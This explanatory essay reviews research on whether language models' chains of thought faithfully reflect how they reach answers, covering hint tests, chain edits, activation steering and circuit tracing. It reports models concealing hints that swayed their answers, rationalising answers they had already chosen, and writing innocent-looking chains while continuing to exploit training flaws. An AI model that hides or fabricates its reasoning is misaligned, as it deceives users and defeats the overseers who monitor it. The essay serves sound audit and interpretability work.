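The text of the chain is the same within each row, so a reader cannot tell whether it is faithful by checking its logic. The invalid but faithful chain would make bad training data, but it would be useful to an auditor because it exposes the mistake.

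Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, divide faithfulness into four conditions. Each step should affect the answer, the answer should depend on the stated reasoning, the chain should mention every important cause (though not every internal calculation), and the reasoning should be sound. They call all four necessary, but also write that soundness is not a strict requirement because a model can reason badly. The second position is better, since otherwise no chain could faithfully report a bad inference.

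Many researchers assume that chains meet this standard. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 about chains of thought. It labeled 21.7% of them as relying on the chains as an account of the model's internal computation, including 14 of the 35 papers on medicine.

### Planting a hint

One test adds something to the prompt that should not affect the answer. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues wrote multiple-choice prompts in which the correct option in every example question had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that letter for the next question even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The chains contained arguments for the chosen option but no mention of the pattern.

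In later experiments, researchers plant an explicit hint. They ask a question with and without it, look for cases where the answer switches to the hinted option, and check whether the chain mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) uses six kinds of hint, including the opinion of a supposed Stanford professor and a claim that an automatic grader counts a certain letter as correct. For any one question, all six hints point to the same randomly chosen wrong option, so differences in their results can't arise because some wrong options are more tempting than others.

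In a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. James Chua and Owain Evans found a rate of 59% for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which lacked the same training in reasoning. The two figures for DeepSeek-R1 are 20 points apart, so the measured rate evidently depends a lot on the choice of hints and the way of counting.

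If the hint changed the answer and the chain doesn't mention it, the chain has omitted an important cause. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that some researchers object that the chain may only be incomplete, perhaps because the model had limited room to write. This is a fair point about the other steps, which may still have contributed to the answer. But the omission still misleads an auditor who wants to know why the model chose that option. A chain that does mention the hint may still be inaccurate about everything else.

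### Removing or changing the chain

Tamera Lanham and colleagues developed another test in 2023. They cut chains short, inserted mistakes or reworded steps, then checked whether the final answer changed. If a model still answers 12 after someone deletes "144 = 12 × 12" from its explanation of √144, it did not need that step.

It is less safe to infer from the effect of an edit how the model reached its original answer. An edited chain may be unlike anything the model would have written, so the answer could change because the text confused the model, even if the model hadn't relied on the missing step. An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the step was unused originally, because the model may have several ways to reach the same answer and use another when one is unavailable.

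In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) used both removal and substitution on five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. The models answered four kinds of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence about a soldier at Iwo Jima using an iPhone contains an anachronism. For each model and task, the researchers took 50 questions the model had answered correctly and replaced its chain with either "..." or a slightly altered version that implied the opposite answer. The ranges in the table cover the five models, and the gains in accuracy are averages.

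| Task | Gain in accuracy from writing a chain | Answers that changed without the chain | Answers that changed with a wrong chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 1.2 points | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Acceptable behavior | −0.2 points | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Plausible sports reports | 9.4 points | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 9.7 points | 0–20% | 18–40% |

On the anachronisms task, the models hardly needed a chain but usually followed a misleading one. A test of whether a model needs a chain therefore does not show whether the chain influences its answer, or vice versa.

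On logical deduction, Qwen 2.5 3B scored 83.2% with chains and 72.4% without, so removing the chain should have changed at least 13% of its correct answers, but it changed none of the 50 tested. This is probably because the prompt in the removal test still included worked examples with full reasoning, while the prompt used to measure accuracy without chains did not. The removal test may therefore understate how much these models rely on writing out their steps.

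### Reading the answer before the chain begins

Cox and colleagues also looked for the answer inside the models. As a model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, at each token. The researchers recorded the activations at the last token before the chain and averaged them separately for questions that the model went on to answer "yes" and "no". The difference between the averages gives a direction:

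w = average activations before "yes" − average activations before "no"

To predict the answer to a new question, a program measures how closely the activations point along w. The standard score for such predictions is the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" case ranks above a randomly chosen "no" case, so guessing would score 0.5. The predictions scored at least 0.98 for anachronisms and acceptable behavior, 0.81 to 0.96 for sports, and 0.69 to 0.88 for logical deduction. In logical deduction, the model apparently does much of the work while it writes.

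A prediction could succeed without w having any influence on the answer. To test for influence, the researchers added a multiple of w to the activations at every later token:

new activations = old activations + αw

A positive α pushes the model towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no". Steering the model this way changed its answers more often than adding a random direction of the same length, especially in the larger models. In one case, a model that had correctly labelled a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi implausible switched to "plausible" and wrote that Messi is a basketball player. In another, a model correctly wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit, then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest.

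The first kind of response, a false premise that supports the new answer, is the best evidence for rationalisation, but it was not the most common. In a random sample of 200 steered chains, GPT-5-mini classified 47 as that kind and 40 as having true premises but a conclusion that did not follow. Another 108 had both a false premise and a conclusion that did not follow, which suggests that steering often just disrupted the reasoning. The intervention also continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it may partly have acted on the answer directly. Stopping it at the end of the chain would help separate these effects.

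The chain can still affect the answer even when an early prediction is strong, since the models often switched from the predicted answer when given a misleading chain. The method worked less well on GPT-OSS 20B, a model trained to reason at length. Its answers were harder to predict on every task except anachronisms, and steering had almost no effect. Cox and colleagues suggest that such models do more of the deciding within the chain.

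### Confirmation bias

A model's early leaning toward an answer can also affect what its chain contains. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, estimated this leaning from the probabilities a model gives to each option when it answers without a chain. They treated the leaning as stronger when the probability was more concentrated on one option. They tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, mostly on questions about everyday knowledge.

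Their most detailed analysis covered Mistral-7B on CommonsenseQA. When the model's initial belief was strong, it wrote shorter chains, argued mainly for one option and gave fewer reasons against the others. The chains also supported its initial answer more often. When the model was confident in a wrong answer without a chain, it mostly still got the question wrong with one. Chains lowered its accuracy slightly on CommonsenseQA, from 71.1% to 69.0%, but raised it from 21.7% to 34.3% on AQuA, a set of algebra problems.

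These are correlations, and strong beliefs may go with easier questions, which need less explanation. A second experiment partly avoids this problem by having one model answer with a chain that another model wrote. Wan and colleagues chose cases where the chain contained enough information to support an answer but the answering model initially favored a different one. On CommonsenseQA, Mistral-7B followed OLMo2-7B's chains 83% of the time when its initial belief was weak and 51% when it was strong. With the roles reversed, the figures were 78% and 50%.

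Some of this resistance may be justified. By Bayes's theorem, a more probable hypothesis takes more evidence to overturn, and the other model's chain could be wrong. Showing that the models resisted too much would require evidence that following the chains more often would have made them more accurate. For an audit, though, the reason for the resistance matters less than the fact that a clear written argument sometimes has little effect on the answer.

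### Tracing the computation

The most direct evidence comes from tracing the computation inside a model. Barez and colleagues describe a case that Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2025. Claude 3.5 Haiku received a trigonometry problem with the hint "the answer is 4" and wrote a derivation in which a cosine of 0.8 led to 4. Lindsey's team mapped which internal features had contributed to each output and found that the hint had influenced the intermediate value. The model had worked backward from 4 to the cosine it needed, 4/5 = 0.8, and presented that as the result of a calculation.

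This is abduction in Peirce's sense, because a cosine of 0.8 would make the answer 4 a matter of course. A reader of the chain could check the cosine with a calculator, but a wrong value might have been an ordinary slip. Only the internal map showed that it came from the hint.

The same team studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One route through the model estimated the size of the total, as if looking up the sum of two numbers near 36 and 60, while other features did more exact addition. Asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding digits and carrying the one. That method is valid, but the description left out a large part of what the model had done.

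Such maps take a lot of work, so researchers have looked for tests that they can run on many questions. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, used sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that break activations down into features, many of which correspond to recognizable concepts. Their test has four steps:

1. The model answers a question directly.
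2. It answers the same question after writing a chain.
3. A program finds the features that are active at the answer in both cases.
4. It removes those features from the direct attempt and measures how far the probability of the answer falls.

Across five models, removing the shared features lowered the probability far more than removing the same number of other active features. The number of shared features poorly predicted the effect of removing them. Cases with above-median overlap had a 54% chance of an above-median effect, compared with 50% for cases in general. Some features that affected the answer never appeared in the words of the chain.

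A large fall in probability shows only that the model relied on the same concepts when it answered directly as when it wrote a chain. Wang and colleagues treat this as a sign of faithfulness, but it could happen either because the chain describes how the model normally solves the problem or because the model had already determined its answer and the chain made no difference. The test also excludes questions where writing the chain changed the answer.

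### Judging a chain by its text

Most people who use a language model cannot inspect its activations and can see only its written chain. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well automatic methods detect unfaithful chains. Two experts labeled chains from four models on questions about logic, mathematics, biology and common misconceptions.

| Final answer | Chains labeled faithful | Chains labeled unfaithful |
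|---|---|---|
| Correct | 605 | 185 |
| Wrong | 189 | 204 |

By these labels, 23% of the chains with correct answers were unfaithful, as were 52% of those with wrong answers. The best detector was a language model that judged the whole chain. Its average F1 score, which combines the share of unfaithful chains it caught with the share of flagged chains that were unfaithful, was about 62 out of 100. A method that inserted mistakes into the chain and checked whether the answer changed scored about 45, and random guessing scored about 32.

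The experts agreed closely with each other, but they could not see what had happened inside the models, so they relied on signs in the text, such as skipped steps or one-sided explanations. More than half of the chains they labeled unfaithful got that label because the reasoning was broken or irrelevant, which is closer to being invalid than unfaithful. The comparison also favors a judge that reads the text, as the experts did, over a test that measures the model's behavior.

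This may be why results differ between studies. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) measures faithfulness from the model's own predictions and finds no consistent link between faithfulness and whether the answer is correct. Other detectors, such as the one in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026), track a model's internal states as it writes. They don't rely on how the text looks, but checking them still requires examples of chains known to be faithful or unfaithful.

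### When the written steps do the work

Much of the evidence that chains don't show how a model reached its answer comes from questions the model can answer without one. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so on a hard problem it may need to write down intermediate results and use them later. The chain is then part of the process that produces the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites studies finding that chains tend to be faithful when the model needs them to perform well. It also cites work on "performative" chains, which continue long after the model has reached its answer.

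But better answers after writing do not prove that the words describe the reasoning. Jacob Pfau and colleagues trained models to write strings of dots before answering, and the models solved problems they could not solve without the dots. The dots meant nothing to a reader, but the extra tokens let the models do more computation. To show that the content of a step matters, researchers have to change it and find that the answer changes accordingly. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) does this by inserting errors and checking whether the model carries them forward.

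An inaccurate chain can still be informative. Suppose a model wrongly calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value, 13, to find the perimeter. The chain doesn't show how the model corrected the mistake, but it still indicates that the model added three sides. Similarly, someone monitoring a model for misconduct may need only one sentence that reveals a plan to cheat. Bowen Baker and colleagues found such evidence in the chains of models that were exploiting flaws in their training tasks. But when they penalized models for suspicious-looking chains, the models learned to write innocent-looking ones and kept cheating.

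Many current models write a long passage of reasoning and then a separate explanation for the user, and the two can disagree. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?*, describe a model that wrote in its reasoning that it was guessing, then gave the user a tidy argument for the option it had guessed. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) planted thoughts in models' reasoning, such as an instruction to leave Einstein out of an answer. The planted thoughts affected the answers, but the models did not disclose this. Where users can see the reasoning, it is therefore usually a better source than the explanation for how the model reached its answer.

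### How people explain themselves

Psychologists have had a similar argument about people. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed evidence that people are sometimes unaware of a stimulus that influenced them, of their response to it, or of the connection between the two. In one of their experiments, shoppers compared identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right. Nobody volunteered position as a reason, and many praised the quality of the fabric.

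Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own responses largely by asking what would plausibly cause such a response. This makes self-explanation a kind of abduction, with the person's own behavior as the observation. Part of their evidence was that observers who were only told about a situation gave much the same reasons as the people who had been in it. If an outsider can produce the same explanation, the person's own explanation need not come from special access to their mind.

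Critics did not accept that people lack such access altogether. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) calls the review selective and argues that the comparison with observers was confounded, because people who do know their reasons may agree with an observer who guessed right. In 1984, K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon defended verbal reports as valuable data, particularly what people say aloud while working on a task rather than what they remember afterwards.

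The experiments on early predictions suggest that a model may settle on an answer before it writes its chain of thought, even though the chain comes first on the page and so looks like thinking aloud. When Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the one, it gave the explanation that anyone familiar with school arithmetic would have guessed. The comparison with people has limits, since a model can learn from human text to describe a method it has never used.

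### When a reconstruction is evidence about a model

A chain written from only a model's question and answer is a how-possibly explanation, and it would fit any other model that gave the same answer. It becomes evidence about a particular model when someone tests its predictions about that model's behavior and rival accounts predict something different. *Position* (2026) describes such a test, in which researchers change a factor presented as decisive in the chain and see whether the model's behavior changes as the chain implies.

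Suppose a model receives evidence about *Alien* that includes both Scott's birthplace and the filming location, and answers "England". We can distinguish three explanations of how it reached that answer by changing one fact at a time.

| How the model reached "England" | Answer if the evidence says Scott was born in Lyon, France | Answer if the evidence says the crew filmed in Ireland |
|---|---|---|
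| From his birthplace | France | England |
| From the filming location | England | Ireland |
| From memory, ignoring the evidence | England | England |

If the answers are "France" and "England", the model probably relied on the birthplace. The original answer could not have shown this, because all three accounts start from it.

The result would still not show whether the model looked up the birthplace first or considered the studio and rejected it. A false statement about a famous director might also make the model treat the evidence differently from usual, so it would be better to repeat the test with invented films and people. Each altered question is also a new run of the model, so the results bear on the original answer only to the extent that the model handles the question the same way each time. An auditor can partly check this by repeating the question.
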